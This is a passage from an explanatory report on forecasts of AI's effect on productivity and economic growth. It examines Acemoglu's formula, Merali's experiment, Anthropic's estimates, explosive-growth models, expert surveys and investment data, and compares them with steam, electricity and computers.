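On reallocated workers, Briggs cited research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu replied that new work is "not a law of nature" and depends on the kind of AI that companies build. Autor's finding is good evidence that displaced workers eventually find other work, but weaker evidence for a particular productivity gain, since new occupations are not necessarily more productive.

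The bank's categories also overlap somewhat. Hulten's theorem already values the labour that AI frees at what it could earn elsewhere. If AI replaces a worker completely, the labour saving on those tasks is 100%, not 27%, so part of what the bank counts as a reallocation gain is a larger cost saving. Of these categories, only new tasks and products are missing from Acemoglu's calculation.

### Does Merali's experiment imply a 20% gain?

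Merali's experiment is better evidence on savings per task than the 2023 studies, because it covered several professions and compared 13 models. Managers, consultants and data analysts did tasks from their own fields, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a supplier's contract, with either a randomly assigned model or no AI. Tasks averaged about 26 minutes, and participants earned $15 for each, plus another $15 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

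People with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses. Basic pay per task was fixed, so this means tasks took them about 45% less time. Their grades also rose, from 3.3 to 3.9. Including bonuses, they earned 146% more per minute.

AI raised basic earnings by $0.83 a minute on analysis and writing tasks, but by only $0.18 on tasks that needed several steps and other software, such as building a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The smaller gain could have been due to chance. Participants had only a chat window with limited tools, so this result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

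On analysis and writing tasks, people scored about 4.3 whether they used the strongest models or weaker ones, while the strongest models working alone scored above 6. Some of AI's potential gain may therefore depend on people learning when to use its work unchanged.

To forecast the whole economy, Merali assumed that the yearly 8% cut in time per task would continue. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, workers with AI would produce 175% more per hour than workers without it. Merali then multiplied three numbers:

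19.9% of tasks × 175% × 57% labour share ≈ 20%

This total does not follow from Acemoglu's formula, for two reasons. The formula needs a cost saving, and 175% is a gain in output per hour. Someone who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 1/2.75 of the time for each task, which saves 64% of the labour. A saving of 175% is impossible. With 64%, the total falls to about 7%. (The distinction matters little for small gains: 14% more output per hour is a 12% saving.)

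The calculation also omits the adjustment for the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating, which is 23%. Merali justifies this by noting that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. But cheap computing does not remove the cost of fitting a system to each business, which is the main reason the share is only 23%. Restoring the adjustment lowers the total to about 1.7%.

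The experiment therefore supports a forecast more than twice Acemoglu's if businesses adopt AI as selectively as he expects, or about ten times his if they use it for every exposed task, but not a forecast of 20%.

### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI, and how long it took with Claude. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude reduced the time by 80%. Anthropic weighted the savings by each occupation's share of American wages and by the time workers spend on each task. It assumed no savings on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

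The 80% figure needs particular care because Anthropic sells Claude, and Claude estimated its own usefulness. In a check on 1,000 software tasks, Claude's time estimates correlated at 0.44 with the actual times, slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But that check only covered how long the work takes without Claude. The conversations don't include the time people later spend checking and correcting the answers, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Controlled experiments have usually found savings of 14% to 56%, though some found a loss.

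The arithmetic matters too. Anthropic measured each gain as the logarithm of the ratio between the two times, so an 80% saving counts as 1.61 instead of 0.8. This is correct if the economy keeps spending the same share of its money on a task as the task gets cheaper. Acemoglu assumes that the share falls, which would make the gain smaller. (With logarithms, Merali's three-number calculation would give about 11%.)

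To get 1.8 points, Anthropic also assumed that every American business adopts AI within ten years and that the models never improve. The first assumption raises the estimate and the second lowers it. Anthropic describes the result as an exercise, not a prediction.

### What newer evidence changes

Anthropic has since lowered its estimate. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Accounting for failures lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to between 1.0 and 1.2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and accounting for essential tasks that AI cannot speed up lowered it further.

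In September 2026 the company published scenarios instead of a single figure. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports scenarios in which AI adds about 0.4, 2 or 7 percentage points a year to American GDP growth up to January 2030. According to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), the outcome depends on how capable AI is, how quickly businesses adopt it and whether displaced workers find new jobs.

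Other forecasters have moved less. In 2025 the OECD economists extended their work to the other G7 countries and gave a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points for the most exposed ones, including the United States. The top of that range was higher than before. In *How will AI impact the labor market*, a later Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs still expected a 15% gain after full adoption, but now thought that AI would displace 9% of workers rather than 7%.

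The 2023 input for exposure now looks clearly too low. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a worker, break each O\*NET task into steps and estimate the time a chatbot could save on each. They found that AI could save at least a quarter of the time on about 7,200 tasks, nearly 40% of the database. In 47% of occupations, at least half the tasks met that threshold. An older method that rates tasks against a list of AI's abilities gave 69%, so some earlier exposure estimates may have been too generous about what AI could do at the time. These figures are simulated rather than measured, and they cover chatbots but not agents.

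Evidence on the saving per task is more mixed. Arnon averaged seven studies published from 2023 to 2025 and found a saving of about 25%, slightly below Acemoglu's 27%. Merali's 45% comes from newer models on short, self-contained tasks. Current agents can do much longer jobs, at least in software, which suggests that businesses that use agents well save more than the older experiments found.

With Arnon's exposure and Merali's 45%, Acemoglu's formula gives a TFP gain of 2.2% over ten years if 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating, and 9.6% if all of them are. Newer evidence has settled this share less than the formula's other inputs. Wan and colleagues found little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where they expected substantial savings. This could be because businesses are still adopting AI, or because the savings are harder to get than the simulations suggest. Apart from physical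 work, the main obstacles in the simulations were privacy rules and companies' own closed software systems.

Neil Thompson, whose MIT laboratory produced the 23% figure, said in the Goldman Sachs podcast that adopting AI would take much longer than improving its abilities. He gave the example of a doctor's office, where an AI system that gives medical advice first needs access to private records. Acemoglu added that most companies still lack reliable, ready-made AI applications, such as an AI version of Microsoft Office, and that having each company build its own would not be very productive. He considers programming an exception because programmers know how to instruct the models and check their work.

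## Could AI raise growth beyond anything on record?

Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year over the past century, doubling about every 35 years. In most forecasts in the previous section, AI raises the level of productivity on top of that trend. Some economists think AI could instead make growth keep accelerating, which they call explosive growth. Their models are mathematically sound, but the results depend on how many tasks still need people.

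### Automating production and automating research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones separates AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas. He first studied both in a 2019 paper of the same name with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones.

In production, people are the scarce input. A company can always buy another machine, but an economy can't build another workforce, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. If machines did every task, including making more machines, this limit would disappear. Output would be proportional to the capital stock, and the growth rate would be:

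share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

If an economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital each year, it grows by 3% a year (20% × 0.4 − 5%). Doubling the productivity of its machines raises growth to 11% a year, and quadrupling it raises growth to 27%. Each improvement in the machines raises the growth rate, whereas in today's economy it mostly raises the level of output. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough on its own to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this increase, but might not cause it alone.

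New ideas get harder to find. Based on earlier estimates, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, assume that once technology has doubled, it takes about seven times as much research to keep it improving at the same rate. Progress therefore accelerates only if each 1% improvement in technology leads to more than 2.9% more research. In their model, a 1% improvement leads to only about 1% more research, because it raises output, and therefore research budgets, by about 1%.

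AI systems that do AI research could make this feedback much stronger. Better software would let the same chips run more of these systems, which would then improve the software again. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, where the equations give infinite output. A real economy can't produce infinite output, so growth would at some point hit a limit that the simulation leaves out. The six-year result also depends on AI being able to do all software research.

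Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) model calculates the pace of automation from investment. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, which determines how many tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. This automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research. But the model assumes that an ideal planner, who in the basic version knows the future, makes the investment decisions, so its results are closer to what is achievable than to what companies will do. It also ignores shortages of training data and does not distinguish manual from mental work, although AI is weakest at manual work.

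### The bottleneck

The main argument against explosive growth is that tasks AI can't do will limit how fast the whole economy can grow. If diagnoses became free, a hospital would still need nurses, and nursing would take up a larger share of its budget.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily businesses replace one task with another that has become cheaper. When σ is below 1, businesses spend less in total on a task as it gets cheaper. If tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free, the cost of producing everything falls to this fraction of its old level:

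(1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ))

If s is 20% and σ is 0.5, the value that Acemoglu uses and that Korinek and colleagues also use, costs fall to 0.8², or 64% of their original level, so the same workers and machines can produce 56% more. Part of this gain comes from moving the freed workers and machines to the remaining tasks, which then have 25% more of both. The rest comes from using more of the free tasks in place of others. As σ approaches zero, businesses can no longer make that substitution, and the gain falls to 25%.

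The table shows how the gain builds up as the tasks get cheaper, with σ at 0.5:

| Cost of the affected tasks | Their share of spending | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 0% |
| A tenth | 7% | 34% |
| A hundredth | 2% | 49% |
| Free | 0% | 56% |

The first tenfold fall in cost adds more than all later ones combined, which helps explain why computers have had a limited effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive.

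Still, a 56% gain spread over ten years would add about 4.6 percentage points a year to growth, more than any forecast in the previous section. But growth would then slow unless AI took over further tasks. With σ at 0.5, output would multiply by 4 if half of all tasks became free, by 100 if 90% did, and by 400 if 95% did. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few tasks. Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of bottlenecks.

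Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate even smaller gains. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% with σ at 0.5. Infinite productivity in cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3. But in these calculations the freed workers stay idle. If they moved to other tasks, the gain from automating cognitive work could be as much as 78%.

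Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to new ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060. The second case starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so it works better as a thought experiment than as a forecast. An explosion also requires machines to take over every task. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

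These results depend on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly businesses automated tasks in the past, a step they call "heroic". On those estimates, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation was actually half as fast, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Korinek and colleagues trace the usual σ of 0.5 to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and report that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is above 1, no task is essential and there is no bottleneck.

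### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic's September 2026 scenarios come from the model by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published. The model first multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the gain on that work, much as Acemoglu does. It then accounts for the extra capital that automation attracts and the time displaced workers spend looking for jobs.

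| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
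| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues call growth of 15.4% unprecedented. American growth peaked at 4.7% during the dot-com boom, in 1999, though it was briefly above 15% in the early 1940s, when the government mobilised the economy for war. To reach 15.4%, AI would have to go from doing 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026 to 30% three and a half years later. Even then, the faster growth would be temporary. The model limits AI to cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers, so this source of growth runs out once AI has taken over their work.

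Most of the extra GDP in the extreme scenario comes from added capital. TFP is only 13% higher than it would be without AI, but the capital stock is 56% larger. If investors were much slower to provide capital, the GDP gain would be 21% instead of 32%, and if they provided any amount at an unchanged return, it would be 43%.

Faster research contributes very little. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Research budgets in the model are a share of GDP, so a 32% larger economy spends 32% more on research. That speeds up the growth of ideas from 1.7% to about 2% a year, and only towards the end of the period. If research spending stayed 32% higher permanently, the stock of ideas would end up about 10% larger, but only after decades.

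The model also leaves out the feedback that drives explosive growth. New ideas in the model don't make AI better at automating work, so any such improvement has to be included in the inputs. Anton Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low. Korinek also worked on the six-year simulation, so the gap between the two results reflects different assumptions more than a split between rival groups of economists.

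Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out recessions, disruption in financial markets, and the possibility that laid-off workers spend less, causing further layoffs. That is a serious omission with unemployment near 12%. Although the model can show the effects of capital arriving slowly, it can't show what happens if investors lose money and stop building.

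### Is AI speeding up research?

Davidson and colleagues point out that AI labs increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. This could start the feedback loop in the models of explosive growth. But AI can take over much of the work without speeding up research by the same proportion. If AI instantly did half of all research work and no task could substitute for another, research would be at most twice as fast, because people would still have to do the other half.

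The evidence AI Frontiers collected in May 2026 on science more broadly was mixed. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had cut the time needed to solve some problems in structural biology from months to hours. But the number of patents per American researcher showed no obvious change in trend, and drug approvals were no faster. Either AI was helping with only parts of the research, or its effects were not yet visible in the figures, since a discovery can take years to become a patent or an approved drug.

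Explosive growth requires discovery to speed up. If each advance is harder than the last, researchers may need more and more help from AI just to maintain a steady pace. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether research output starts to grow with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.

### Which limits would last?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The main candidates are:

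| Limit | Why it could last | Why it could give way |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Rewiring an old building or calming a confused patient at night may need people for decades. | Better robots could take on work outside the cognitive occupations. |
| Adoption | Licensing, liability and insurance rules slow the use of AI, especially in medicine, according to AI Frontiers. | AI could do some of the compliance work itself. |
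| Research | Ideas get harder to find, and people still choose which questions to study. | The number of AI researchers can grow with the supply of chips. |
| Energy and resources | Computing uses power and gives off heat, and the supply of land is fixed. | Better chips and software do more with the same power. |

Slow adoption can prevent record growth even though it mainly delays the gains, because a 56% gain spread over 40 years adds only 1.1 percentage points to annual growth.

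Physical work is a more fundamental limit. Without much better robots, growth would slow after a large one-off gain, even if cognitive work were free. Korinek and colleagues do not look past 2030, largely because they do not model advances in robotics.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by Bayesian Investor responding to Jones and Tonetti, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest case. Its forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner. Davidson and colleagues' reply is logically sound, but it makes the answer depend on how fast automation happens, including automation of physical work, and neither the simulation nor the blog post settles that.

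GDP figures will not settle the question soon either, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues appears after 2027. The share of work done with AI would be an earlier sign. It rises from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 4% by 2030 in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one.

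## What do surveyed experts and investors expect?

Researchers mainly estimate the probabilities of growth scenarios like these by asking experts or by inferring investors' beliefs from how they use their money. Economists in a detailed 2026 survey expect AI to improve a lot while growth stays close to normal. Estimates from investment data are much higher, but most of the difference comes from added assumptions.

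### The Chicago Fed and Forecasting Research Institute survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public, and 38 superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

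*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, calls the 69 economists "leading". That is generous, since only two came from the group of well-known economists the researchers invited, and 63% had never published in one of the field's top five journals. But almost all of them study AI, growth or technological change. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, so those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

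Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but businesses need not be using it yet.

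Economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, with the two AI groups combined.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Growth in 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
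| Growth in 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Economists expect total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.5% a year in 2045–2049. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect 2.0% and 2.5%.

The economists' 2.5% forecast for GDP growth is above the typical government or private forecast, which Karger and colleagues put at 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The White House budget office's forecast is higher, at 2.8%. But American growth averaged 2.4% over the five years to 2025, so the economists expect almost no acceleration.

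### Why do large advances in AI add so little growth?

The economists' overall forecast follows from their other answers. For 2025–2029 they expect growth of 2.0% if progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Using their probabilities as weights gives:

(39% × 2.0) + (47% × 2.6) + (14% × 3.3) ≈ 2.5%

So the respondents considered rapid progress when they forecast growth. It is puzzling that they expect growth of only 3.3% even if AI comes to outperform people at most tasks.

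Part of the answer is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the growth figure is an average over the five years before. The same averaging makes the Anthropic Institute's scenarios look much less dramatic. Growth in its extreme scenario reaches 15.4% in the final year but averages about 7.6% over 2025–2029. Growth in its substantial scenario averages about 3.6%, close to what the economists expect from rapid progress.

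In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Their other forecasts fit this explanation, since they expect AI to assist with only 10% of working hours in 2030, or 24% if progress is rapid. Slow adoption is a less convincing explanation for 2050, when they expect AI to assist with 62% of working hours in the rapid scenario but growth to be only 3.5%. A boom could occur in the 2030s without showing up in either five-year period. However, they expect the median household's income to be only 24% higher in 2050 than in 2023, which suggests they don't expect a boom that reaches most families.

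Economists also cited ageing, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of power, chips and data centres. Ageing and trade wars would slow growth in every scenario, so they don't explain why rapid progress adds so little compared with slow progress. The usual argument that physical work holds back the rest of the economy should not apply in a scenario with such capable robots. But the respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed slower progress in robotics, in which case physical work would still hold back the economy.

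GDP growth also understates what the economists expect AI to do for productivity, because they expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, 55% of adults are working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 59% in the slow one. Labour productivity grows by 4.0% a year in 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one. The difference of two percentage points a year is larger than Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5.

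Respondents may instead have stayed too close to past trends, which the questionnaire displayed prominently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it, for example by hiding the charts from half of the respondents. Some economists justified their forecasts by noting that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. That argument is reasonable, though weaker if AI can do most of what people do. A separate expert panel from February 2026 provides slight evidence that forecasts stayed too close to past trends. Its members thought rapid progress more likely, but their growth forecasts were very similar.

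The researchers checked that each person's probabilities added up to 100% and that their forecasts for the scenarios fitted their overall forecast. They invited anyone whose answers failed a check to revise them, but the revisions changed the results little. These checks rule out careless arithmetic, but they can't show whether 3.3% is a sensible forecast for such a world. In a later step, the researchers found that 11% to 21% of economists, depending on the question, gave an overall range of outcomes that was too narrow to fit the range they gave for rapid progress. Anchoring would produce this inconsistency, but the method of fitting curves to their answers could also be responsible.

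Economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3% of the variation in forecasts, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16%. Nearly all of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham, however, had concluded from published forecasts that economists mainly disagree about AI itself. The survey may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of disagreement, because two people who both imagine "rapid" progress may be imagining different AI capabilities.

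### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI on 11–23 August 2026 through the polling company Morning Consult. They did not ask about growth. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 at six of eight tasks, which ranged from writing business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. The median respondent also expected people to use AI for 40% of the tasks it could do, and to finish a suitable task in about a third less time. Views on time savings varied widely, with about 30% expecting none even on suitable tasks and 49% expecting AI to cut the time at least in half.

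Korinek and colleagues ran their model on each person's answers, using only the 3,259 members of the public who answered all five questions needed. The model's median result was GDP 8.6% above its path without AI by 2030, with growth of 5.3% in the final year. That result averages about 3.7% growth a year over 2025–2029. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for their own growth forecasts, the median was 2.4%.

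People may not have thought through what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or they may expect obstacles that the model leaves out. The model's inputs may also be too high. Workers in cognitive occupations expected AI to be able to do the work that takes up only 27% of their own hours by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied that it could do 71% of knowledge work. If the lower figure is right, AI could do about 17% of all tasks, less than in the modest scenario.

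### What interest rates can reveal

People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a researcher at the investment firm Point72, use a standard model in which:

safe interest rate = impatience + expected growth − allowance for risk

The interest rate here is adjusted for inflation, and impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. If everyone were certain that growth would be one percentage point faster, the rate would rise by the same amount.

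Uncertain growth has a smaller effect on the safe interest rate. In this model, AI raises productivity in rare jumps, with a 4% chance of one each year after 2030. Expected long-run growth is about 7% a year, but people still save in case no jump comes. Once AI dominates the economy, the chance of further jumps raises the safe rate by about 2 percentage points if people have a fairly low risk aversion of 1. The rise is half a point at a risk aversion of 3 and less than a tenth of a point at 6.

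Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in American government bond yields. If yields barely moved, that would therefore be weak evidence that investors expect no boom.

The 4% chance comes from share prices. In May 2026 the dividends of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, were about 1% of its price. If shareholders require a return of 8% after inflation, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter assume that occasional jumps will make the AI sector grow at that rate. The inference is fragile because the 8% is partly an assumption and because companies also return cash by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

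### What investment implies

Companies should invest more when they expect more demand for what the new equipment can produce. Wachter and Wachter apply this idea to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion on capital expenditure in 2022, before the AI boom. If that was just enough to replace what wore out at 25% a year, they owned $620 billion worth of equipment. Their actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. That includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which Wachter and Wachter estimated because none of the companies had given a formal forecast.

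Much of this money replaces worn-out equipment. The rest is enough to make the stock about 2.7 times as large:

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, and dividing by 1.75 accounts for three years of wear on the larger stock. In the model, companies expand their equipment in proportion to productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has risen to 2.7 times its earlier level. The sector was about 3% of the economy, so that rise would add roughly 5% to GDP by 2030.

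To get higher figures, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030:

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58 points | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty rather than deriving it from investment data, and they note that industry forecasts for the period vary widely. The spending itself therefore supports only the 5-point gain, which is not far from what the economists expect. Their forecasts for 2025–2029 imply that moderate progress adds about 3 points more than slow progress, and rapid progress about 6.5 points more.

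Even the 5 points reflects only what managers appear to believe, and they could be wrong about AI, as telecoms companies were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They could also be right about AI but underestimate how much their rivals will build. If five companies each build enough data centres to serve 40% of the market, they end up with twice the capacity they need. To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter redid the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity was still 2.0 times for Amazon and 6.1 times for Oracle. Investment can also understate the gains if managers are cautious or hold back capacity to keep prices high.

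Another problem is that companies invest for profit, which is not the same as higher output. The model would count Google's spending to defend its search business as a sign of higher productivity, even if it added nothing to GDP.

The calculation also can't show whether AI investment will fail financially, because it assumes that the last dollar invested earns its required return. It is better read as an estimate of how much productivity has to rise for the spending to pay off. Wachter and Wachter write that the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history" if the boom does not materialise.

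## How did steam, electricity and computers raise productivity?

Optimists and sceptics about AI both cite electricity and the personal computer. Goldman Sachs's economists point to the productivity booms that followed, while many of the economists in the 2026 survey point to the decades that passed first. Both readings fit the record:

| Technology | First commercial use | Effect clear in national figures | Peak contribution to yearly growth |
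|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | 1712 | 1830–50 | 0.4 points, 1850–70 |
| Electric power (US) | 1882 | 1920s | 0.7 to 1.0 points, 1919–29 |
| Computers (US) | 1951 | Late 1990s | 1.1 to 1.8 points, late 1990s |

Under Anthropic's first estimate, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year, matching the highest estimate for computers at their peak, and would sustain that rate for ten years.

### Steam

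Thomas Newcomen's steam engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and James Watt patented a much more efficient engine in 1769. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth in 1800–30, the later part of the industrial revolution. The estimate includes both the extra engines and railways per worker and the falling cost of running them.

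Water wheels remained cheaper than steam engines for many users. Steam power cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, and by 1830 it had only just caught up with water power. High-pressure engines, which became practical for textile mills in the 1840s, needed less than half as much coal, and by 1870 the yearly cost had fallen to £8. Steam's contribution to productivity growth peaked at 0.38 percentage points a year in 1850–70, of which railways accounted for 0.26 points. Crafts puts the delay after Watt's engine at about 80 years.

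### Electricity and the factory with one motor

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and electric motors probably first drove factory machinery a year later. But in 1899 they still provided less than 5% of American factories' capacity for driving machines, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). By 1929 they provided 78%.

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside them. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Electrification typically went through three stages:

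1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Little else changed.
2. They used several motors, each driving a short shaft and a group of machines. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of costs.
3. They gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and put up lighter buildings. Factories often reported 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers.

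Francis Crocker, the professor who summarised those reports in 1901, had co-founded a company that made electric motors, so the reports may overstate the benefits. But even allowing for some exaggeration, the benefits would be much larger than a saving of under 1%.

The third stage took decades because the old factories still worked, and replacing them early was not profitable. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) adds that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. One shoe factory in Maine still used shafts and belts in 1962. When companies built many new plants in the 1920s, TFP in American manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year, after three decades of growth below 1%. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this episode to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity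 much, according to the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

Electricity's share of the 1920s boom is less certain. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, estimates that electricity added 0.98 percentage points a year to American growth in 1919–29. That includes 0.7 points from spillovers, which are efficiency gains beyond what the new equipment itself explains, such as from better factory layouts. This estimate relies on a comparison between industries, in which TFP accelerated most where individual motors spread fastest. It attributes about 45% of manufacturing's TFP growth to those motors.

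But Ford's assembly-line methods also spread in the same decade, and the end of mass immigration helped push industrial wages, relative to prices, 50% to 70% above their level ten years earlier, which gave employers a reason to use labour better. Using newer data, *A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2015) attributes only 28% of manufacturing's TFP growth to electricity. Putting that share into the earlier calculation lowers the peak from 0.98 points to about 0.7.

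### Solow's paradox

Companies began selling computers in 1951. In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow wrote in a New York Times book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as Solow's paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4% a year in 1929–66 to almost zero in 1966–89.

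Economists gave three main explanations: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains would come only after a long and expensive transition. David favoured the third and gave office work as an example. Personal computers made it easier to produce a good-looking business letter, but they also brought style sheets, file servers, backups and troubleshooting, which could take up the time saved.

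Computers added little to growth in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because they were still a small part of the economy's capital. Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Federal Reserve, calculated that hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software 0.7% in 1987–93. Even with the stock of each growing by 15% or more a year, together they could add only about 0.26 percentage points to yearly growth.

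Sichel and a colleague, Stephen Oliner, later made broader estimates that include communications equipment and the gains from producing computers. The table groups their figures, as Crafts gives them, in percentage points a year:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using computers | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
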